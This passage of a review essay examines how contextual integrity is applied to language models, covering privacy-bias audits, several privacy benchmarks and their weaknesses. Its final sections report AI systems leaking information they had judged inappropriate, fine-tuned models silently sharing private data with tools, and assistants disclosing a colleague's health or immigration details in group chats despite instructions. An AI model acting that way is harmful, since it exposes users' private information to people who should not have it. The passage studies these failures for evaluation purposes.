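| Five parameters describe a flow | 7 | ConfAIde used three parameters, and Hartmann and colleagues mentioned none |
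| The heuristic tests legitimacy | 0 | did not mention the heuristic |

The only paper that met the first tenet introduced CI-Bench, a set of 44,100 synthetic test cases for AI assistants. The paper failed the second tenet because some of its authors rated the flows themselves, and they acknowledged that their ratings might not reflect norms.

The marking is strict. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues failed the second tenet even though they explicitly asked their eight annotators to judge what the population expects, not to give their own preferences. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu identify no work on language models that passes this tenet, so it is hard to tell what a passing paper would look like. Three of the papers that scored zero on the fourth tenet, including the one on AirGapAgent, deliberately left the legitimacy of norms out of scope. The review still establishes that researchers were using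 stand-ins for norms and that most were measuring something other than appropriate flow.

The first version of the position paper called this practice "CI-washing". The second version dropped the term, and its title says that contextual integrity "is inadequately applied" to language models. The new wording is fairer because "washing" suggests an intent to mislead, while Shvartzshnaider and Duddu attribute much of the problem to confusion between disciplines.

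### Work since the review

Later researchers have done little better by this standard. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PrivaCI-Bench*, cite the four tenets but build a test of legal compliance. They collected 6,351 samples and asked models whether each was permitted, prohibited or outside the scope of a given law. The laws include HIPAA (the main US health privacy law), the GDPR and the European Union's AI Act. They describe flows with all five parameters, which meets the third tenet, but they use the law as the norm and do not apply the heuristic.

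Some of their labels are questionable even as judgments about what the law allows. For the GDPR, the prohibited samples come from real cases, but many of the permitted ones come from technology companies' privacy policies, on the reasoning that firms write these carefully to meet legal standards. This treats a company's description of what it does with data as evidence that the law permits it.

The results are still useful for comparing how well models describe a flow with how well they judge it. In multiple-choice questions about the parameters, models from 2024 and early 2025 scored about 90% when the wrong options were obviously wrong and about 60% when they were close to the right one. On the legal questions, the best score was 78% for the AI Act and 72% for a small set of cases from the American Civil Liberties Union, where always answering "prohibited" would have scored 84%. Giving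 the models the correct parameters improved their legal judgements, and giving them the applicable law improved those judgements further.

Hassanpour and Yang (2026) review 12 studies in *Contextual Integrity in Large Language Models* but do not cite the position paper. They say that applying the theory to language models means using only the information essential to a task, and they liken this to data minimization, a reading that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu had criticized. They compare the 12 studies with a 2006 formal model of contextual integrity that Nissenbaum co-wrote. The model covers elements such as roles, messages and policies but has no counterpart to the heuristic, so the review cannot reveal that the ethical step is missing.

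Hassanpour and Yang are better on how researchers label norms. They found that only two of the benchmarks report how much annotators agreed, and that none systematically varies the annotators' culture. They also found that the benchmarks label flows as simply appropriate or inappropriate, even where people legitimately disagree. They recommend graded labels, which would suit scenarios like the emailed password.

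### Whether ordinary users can apply the theory

Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, accept much of this diagnosis but are pessimistic about the remedy. They reviewed 31 papers and 11 publicly available tools for protecting what people type into chatbots. Over three-quarters of the papers and all the tools offered one method for every use. They agree that researchers have reduced contextual integrity to compliance or minimization, but they call it "a distant ideal" because applying it takes knowledge of each domain and of what counts as sensitive there. One of their imagined users, Tao, wants help with casual emails in a second language and would find that requirement too demanding.

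This is a good objection to any tool that leaves the analysis to its user. It is weaker against the theory, because patients rely on medical confidentiality without being able to explain it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu assign the analysis to experts and institutions, and Tao would only use the result. Ganesh and colleagues also argue that a tool can be easy to use or adaptable to many domains, but not both. That seems too strong, since an assistant could work out the context, and the models that Li and colleagues tested could already identify much of it. The assistant would still need the right norms, and someone has to work those out for every context in which people use it.

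Ganesh and colleagues offer recommendations that would make the norm easier to find. They want developers to build separate versions of their products for different applications, and cite ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare, both announced in January 2026, as examples. They also want researchers to test privacy tools in specific contexts and users to learn more about privacy. A separate health product gives the analyst a starting point, but it doesn't settle which flows are appropriate, because a patient may use the same product to write to an employer about sick leave.

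### Existing norms, and who decides

As Nissenbaum intended, the heuristic keeps the theory from simply favouring whatever people already do, because it can justify a new practice that breaks an old norm. It deals less well with bad norms that nobody breaks. Doctors in many countries used to keep a cancer diagnosis from the patient and tell the family instead. An AI assistant that did the same would have followed the norm of the time, so an analyst using the four-step procedure would not have reached the heuristic, which applies only after a breach. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu acknowledge that norms can be unjust, and quote Nissenbaum's remark that they may reveal "the oppressive victories of some interests over others." An analyst could catch such cases by applying the heuristic to every norm, but that would be a much larger job.

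Other critics doubt that the theory gives definite answers. The sociologist James Rule (2019), in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents*, criticized Nissenbaum's normative arguments. According to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Rule and two other scholars, Michael Birnhack and Alexandra Prégent, separately concluded that the theory is ambiguous and does not produce determinate results. The transcription example partly supports them, but the heuristic still narrows the dispute by identifying a fact worth investigating (whether patients hold back) and a question of fairness that would remain afterwards.

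To settle what remains, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, citing a 2024 work by Susser and Bonotti, propose deliberation among expert groups, both to agree on norms and to judge flows that break them. This is a sensible answer to the objection that surveys only count preferences, because people who deliberate have to give reasons and can change their minds. But the groups they name as examples are academic researchers, government representatives and industry professionals. In the transcription case, the deliberation would include the vendor's industry but might leave out the patients.

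That omission matters because *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* warns that the theory would systematically favour "data-hungry corporations" if it became a legal standard. For example, a company could make a practice so common that people come to expect it, then defend it as the norm. The heuristic protects against this only if someone independent of the company applies it.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also do not explain what happens if the experts fail to agree, or what a system should do in the meantime. A hospital committee that included patients could probably decide on the transcription tool within a few months. But an email assistant handles new kinds of flow every day and has to send or withhold each message immediately, so for now its developer decides.

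## Testing how a language model judges information flows

If an email assistant decides on messages one at a time, its developer relies on the language model's judgments of what is appropriate. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu propose a way to measure those judgments in *Privacy Bias in Language Models* (2026), written for the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium. In their audit, a tester shows a model many vignettes, each a short description of one information flow, and asks how acceptable each flow is.

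### Privacy bias and its delta

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu define privacy bias as the appropriateness value of an information flow in a model's responses. If a model answers "somewhat acceptable" to a question about a fitness tracker that sends its owner's heart rate to a doctor, that answer is its privacy bias for that flow. The name is a little unfortunate because "bias" usually means a fault, and even a model that rates every flow correctly has privacy biases.

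The privacy bias delta is the gap between the model's rating and an expected rating. A gap may indicate a privacy violation. In an earlier version of the paper, *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models* (2024), Shvartzshnaider and Duddu give a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

Δ = E[D(A, T)]

Here A is the model's rating of a flow, T is the expected rating, D is a measure of the distance between them, and E is the average over the flows in the test. Suppose ratings run from 1 (strongly unacceptable) to 5 (strongly acceptable). The model gives one flow a 4 where the expected rating is 2.5, and another a 2 where the expected rating is 3.5. Both distances are 1.5, so their average, the delta, is also 1.5. The expected rating can come from a norm, a law or a survey. A tester without an expected rating can still use A to compare models.

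Shvartzshnaider and Duddu intend the metric for three groups. Model trainers could use it to evaluate the ethical and social effects of their models, for example by checking whether a new version has become more permissive about health data. Service providers could use it to choose a model that suits their context. A clinic choosing a booking assistant, for instance, might reject a model that judges it acceptable for insurers to see all patient data. Policymakers could run the same tests on products already on the market. The clinic's task is probably the easiest, because it knows which information flows matter to it and can write vignettes about them.

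### Rewording the question and shuffling the answers

A language model's answer can change when a tester rewords the question without changing its meaning. Models may also pick an option because of its place in the list. If a model tends to pick the first option and "strongly acceptable" comes first, the tester may record approval of a flow that the model would rate differently if the options were reordered.

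In the position paper, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu found that none of the works they reviewed had controlled for rewording or answer order. Several, including the one that introduced ConfAIde, had averaged repeated answers to the same prompt. Averaging accounts for randomness in the model's output, but a model that consistently gives the same answer to one prompt can still change it when someone rephrases the question.

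The audit handles this by asking each question in many forms. In the preprint, the procedure for the open models was as follows.

1. Write a vignette that states all five parameters, and ask for a rating on a five-point scale.
2. Have ChatGPT reword the prompt ten times, which makes 11 wordings with the original.
3. Present each wording with three random orders of the answer scale, for 11 × 3 = 33 prompts.
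4. Keep the vignette if enough of the answers agree, and discard it otherwise.

"Enough" can mean a simple majority (at least 50%) or a stricter one (at least 67%). A vignette with 24 matching answers out of 33 (73%) passes both thresholds, while one with 20 (61%) passes only the first. The model also had to give a valid answer to at least 30 of the prompts. For OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu used three wordings and three orders, and required valid answers to all nine prompts.

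The researchers chose not to average the model's answers, because an average can misrepresent them. If half the answers were "strongly acceptable" and the other half "strongly unacceptable", the average would be neutral even though the model never gave a neutral answer.

The simple majority is a lenient test, however. It accepts a vignette when only 17 of 33 answers agree, and the preprint's comparisons between models use this threshold. The discarded vignettes also deserve more attention. A real user asks a question in one wording, so a model whose answer changes with the wording is a risk in itself. An auditor should report which and how many flows failed the test, along with the ratings of those that passed.

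### Results for smart-home devices

Most of the results come from 6,912 smart-home vignettes that Noah Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and others wrote for a 2018 survey. The vignettes combine eight devices, such as a door lock and a sleep monitor, with eight recipients, from the owner's doctor to government intelligence agencies. They also differ in the type of information and the transmission principle. At 33 prompts each, the full set takes about 228,000 prompts per model.

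On the project page for *Privacy Bias in Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu compare gpt-4o-mini with Meta's llama-3.1-8B. They report that gpt-4o-mini rated flows as somewhat or strongly acceptable for all devices, recipients and types of information, even if the recipient would use the information for advertising or store it indefinitely. Llama-3.1-8B rated flows under those two conditions as somewhat unacceptable. Both models accepted flows to which the owner had consented.

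The preprint reports the opposite result for gpt-4o-mini. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu wrote there that the model consistently rated advertising and indefinite storage as somewhat or strongly unacceptable for both the fitness tracker and the personal assistant. Slides for Duddu's talk, *Subtleties in Applying Contextual Integrity to Language Models*, give the same result as the preprint.

This is a substantial discrepancy. The people in the 2018 survey rated advertising and indefinite storage lowest of all the conditions. According to the preprint, gpt-4o-mini's ratings agreed with theirs, but according to the 2026 version the model was far more permissive, and a company making a smart speaker would have a reason to avoid it. The project page has no explanation. OpenAI may have updated the model, or the researchers may have filtered the answers differently or corrected a mistake. The 2026 version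 should take precedence because it is the published one and the symposium lists its code and data as "Reproduced". Readers who look for the paper on the preprint server arXiv should check the title, because they may get the earlier text.

### Model size, preference tuning and quantization

To see what influences the ratings, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also tested six versions of tulu-2, a family of open models. The models had either 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each size came in a base version, a version tuned on human preferences between answers, and a quantized version, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory.

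Smaller and larger models sometimes gave opposite ratings. In the preprint, the smaller base and preference-tuned models rated it strongly unacceptable for a fitness tracker to send its owner's heart rate to close family in an emergency, while the larger ones rated it strongly acceptable. The smaller models look plainly wrong here, since most people would want their family to know in an emergency.

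Quantization could also change a model's judgment. When a fitness tracker posted its owner's eating habits to the owner's social media accounts, as its privacy policy permitted, the base models rated this strongly acceptable and the quantized ones rated it strongly unacceptable. But quantization made no difference for a personal assistant that tells its owner's doctor, in an emergency, when the owner is at home. Both small models rated this unacceptable and both large ones rated it acceptable, quantized or not.

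With or without preference tuning, most models rated it strongly unacceptable for a fitness tracker to send data to intelligence agencies, and most rated this more acceptable if the owner consented.

According to the project page, ratings generally vary with a model's size and optimization, even among models with similar training data. This finding doesn't support a simple rule, such as that larger models have better privacy judgement. An audit therefore applies only to the configuration tested, and a company that audits a model and then compresses it to run on a phone has to audit it again.

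These models are also small and old. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu say in the preprint that limited computing resources kept them from testing models with more than 13 billion parameters. The examples show that configuration can change a rating, but they are poor evidence of how the leading models of 2026 would rate the same flows.

### Typing errors and dialect

A follow-up at York University suggests that 11 wordings may be too few, or at least too similar. In *PARSE* (2026), a master's thesis written under Shvartzshnaider's guidance, John Lacalamita tested privacy bias on 1,411 vignettes about education. One is about whether a student's classmates may share the student's attendance record with the university librarian if the student is performing poorly. Lacalamita rewrote each vignette with grammatical changes, typing errors or dialect, and compared the new rating with the original.

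Small grammatical changes, such as dropping "the", changed GPT-4o-mini's rating in 7% to 13% of vignettes. Spacing errors changed it in 43%, and a rewrite in African American Vernacular English changed it in 42%. Llama 3.2's ratings were less stable. Spacing errors changed about 90% of its valid ratings and lowered them by an average of 2.1 points on the five-point scale. A third model, DeepSeek-7B, gave no valid answer to 85% of the original prompts, mostly because it wrote long explanations instead of choosing a label, so its results are less reliable.

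The direction of the change is more worrying than its frequency. Typing errors and dialect nearly always made the models stricter, though Indian English was an exception for two of them. A majority vote over many prompts can reduce random noise, but it can't correct a shift that affects every prompt of a certain kind. A model could therefore pass the consistency test on 33 cleanly written prompts yet give stricter advice to someone who types badly. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu recommend prompt variants that cover the inputs a model is likely to receive in practice, so an auditor following their method could include misspelled ones.

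The dialect results need some caution because GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewrites, and Lacalamita acknowledges that they may be caricatures. In the "Gen Z" version of the attendance example, the classmates "spill the tea" (gossip) to a "book guru". Gossiping is arguably a different and worse information flow than sharing a record, so a model that rates it lower may be right. The typing errors do not have this problem because a program inserted them by fixed rules.

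### Weaknesses in the delta

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu needed expected ratings to calculate the delta, but they had none for the smart-home vignettes. In the preprint, they took 98 ConfAIde prompts that people had already rated and subtracted the average human rating from each model's average rating. Most models had a nonzero delta on a large share of the flows. The mean delta was closest to zero for the larger preference-tuned tulu-2 model and, more surprisingly, for the smaller quantized one.

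A mean near zero is weak evidence of agreement. The formula uses a distance, which cannot be negative, but Shvartzshnaider and Duddu describe the calculation as a plain difference. If they kept the signs, errors in opposite directions would cancel out. In the example with ratings of 4 and 2, the gaps are +1.5 and −1.5, so their mean is zero even though the model was wrong about both flows. Averaging the absolute gaps would avoid this.

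The quantized model's good score is also doubtful because its answers to the smart-home vignettes varied a lot with wording. According to Duddu's slides, bias can't be measured reliably when the delta is zero but the variance is high. The consistency test did not screen out such cases here, because Shvartzshnaider and Duddu averaged all the answers to match the averaged human ratings.

The ConfAIde prompts are also an awkward choice because they omit two of the five parameters of contextual integrity. A request for more context would therefore be consistent with the theory, but in the preprint, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu removed such replies before analysing the ratings.

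A more basic difficulty is that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu use survey averages as expected ratings, although they hold that preferences are not norms. Suppose that patients rate the duty to report diseases 2 out of 5 on average and a model rates it 4. The delta of 2 looks like a potential violation, even though they consider the duty legitimate. Tuning the model to remove the delta would make it worse by their own standard.

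The preprint partly acknowledges this in a footnote, which warns that surveys and laws may not reflect privacy norms, but its conclusion still gives ConfAIde as an example in which "the true norm" is known. Duddu's slides give a more defensible account. They present privacy bias as a general measure that works with any expected value, or with none, and leave the ethical assessment for afterwards. The delta is then a distance from whatever standard the auditor has chosen, and the auditor has to defend that choice. Auditors can use it to pick out flows for experts to examine with the contextual integrity heuristic, but it cannot replace the experts' judgement.

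### Consistent answers and training data

In the preprint, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also wanted to use the ratings as evidence of what a model's secret training data contains. They assumed that a model answers more consistently about information flows when its training data covered whether those flows are appropriate. For instance, they inferred from the models' strong approval of flows with consent that the data contained the same attitude, which is common in privacy law.

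That is plausible but hard to establish this way. A model might rate flows with consent as more acceptable because its developers rewarded such answers during later tuning, or because the word "consent" makes almost any request sound reasonable. It might also apply a general rule consistently to a flow absent from its training data. The tulu-2 results are also a problem for the inference, because models with similar training data gave opposite ratings. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu respond that different optimizations make models learn different aspects of the data. If so, a rating reflects both the optimization and the data, and the audit cannot separate them.

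Duddu later listed whether consistent answers reflect training data as ongoing work. The published version removed training data from the title and from the definition of privacy bias. This is an improvement, because a clinic choosing a model needs to know how it rates information flows but doesn't need to know where the ratings came from.

### From ratings to behaviour

A model's judgment of a flow does not guarantee that it will act accordingly. Wang and colleagues had already found cases in which DeepSeek-R1 judged a flow correctly and then leaked the information. An audit of ratings would score the model as correct in those cases.

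Ordinary changes to a model can also damage how it handles information, without any obvious sign. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on data for a particular job. They found that harmless-looking data could make models share information inappropriately with software tools and carry it from one context into another. The causes included training for helpfulness and training on emotional conversations or on code that prints its internal variables. The effect appeared in six models and with five sets of training data.

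The fine-tuned models still did well on standard tests of safety and usefulness, so Goel and colleagues call the problem a "silent failure". This strengthens the case for auditing privacy separately and repeating the audit after fine-tuning. If a clinic picks a model for its good privacy ratings and then trains it to be more helpful to patients, the model may get worse at protecting privacy.

The audit also doesn't cover group conversations, because each vignette names a single recipient. If an assistant has access to three sensitive facts about its user and posts to a chat with 12 colleagues, there are 36 combinations of fact and recipient to consider. One message can reveal a fact to all 12 people, even if only one of them should know it.

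*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 562 invented workplace conversations and includes newer models than the privacy bias papers. The assistant speaks for one employee and has notes about that person's preferences and private circumstances, such as a health condition or immigration status. A colleague then asks a legitimate question, for example about scheduling. A good answer takes the employee's constraints into account without revealing the reason for them.

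For a fair comparison, the researchers also ran the conversations with only one person able to see the reply. In both settings, they told the assistant who should not receive the sensitive information.

| Model | Leaks, one recipient | Leaks, group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.0% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.9% |

Six of the seven models tested leaked more often in group conversations. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, leaked in most conversations of either kind. Ruzzetti and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard it is to keep track of who already knows what. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the small open models, but they still leaked in about a quarter of group conversations, which is poor for an assistant with explicit instructions.

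Shvartzshnaider and Duddu would recognize a weakness in the benchmark, which counts any disclosure of the private information as a leak, whoever receives it. If the group includes a manager who has to arrange lighter duties for an employee with a bad back, it might be appropriate to tell the manager about the injury, but probably not the whole team. A test closer to the theory would give each person in the chat a role and judge the flow to each one separately.
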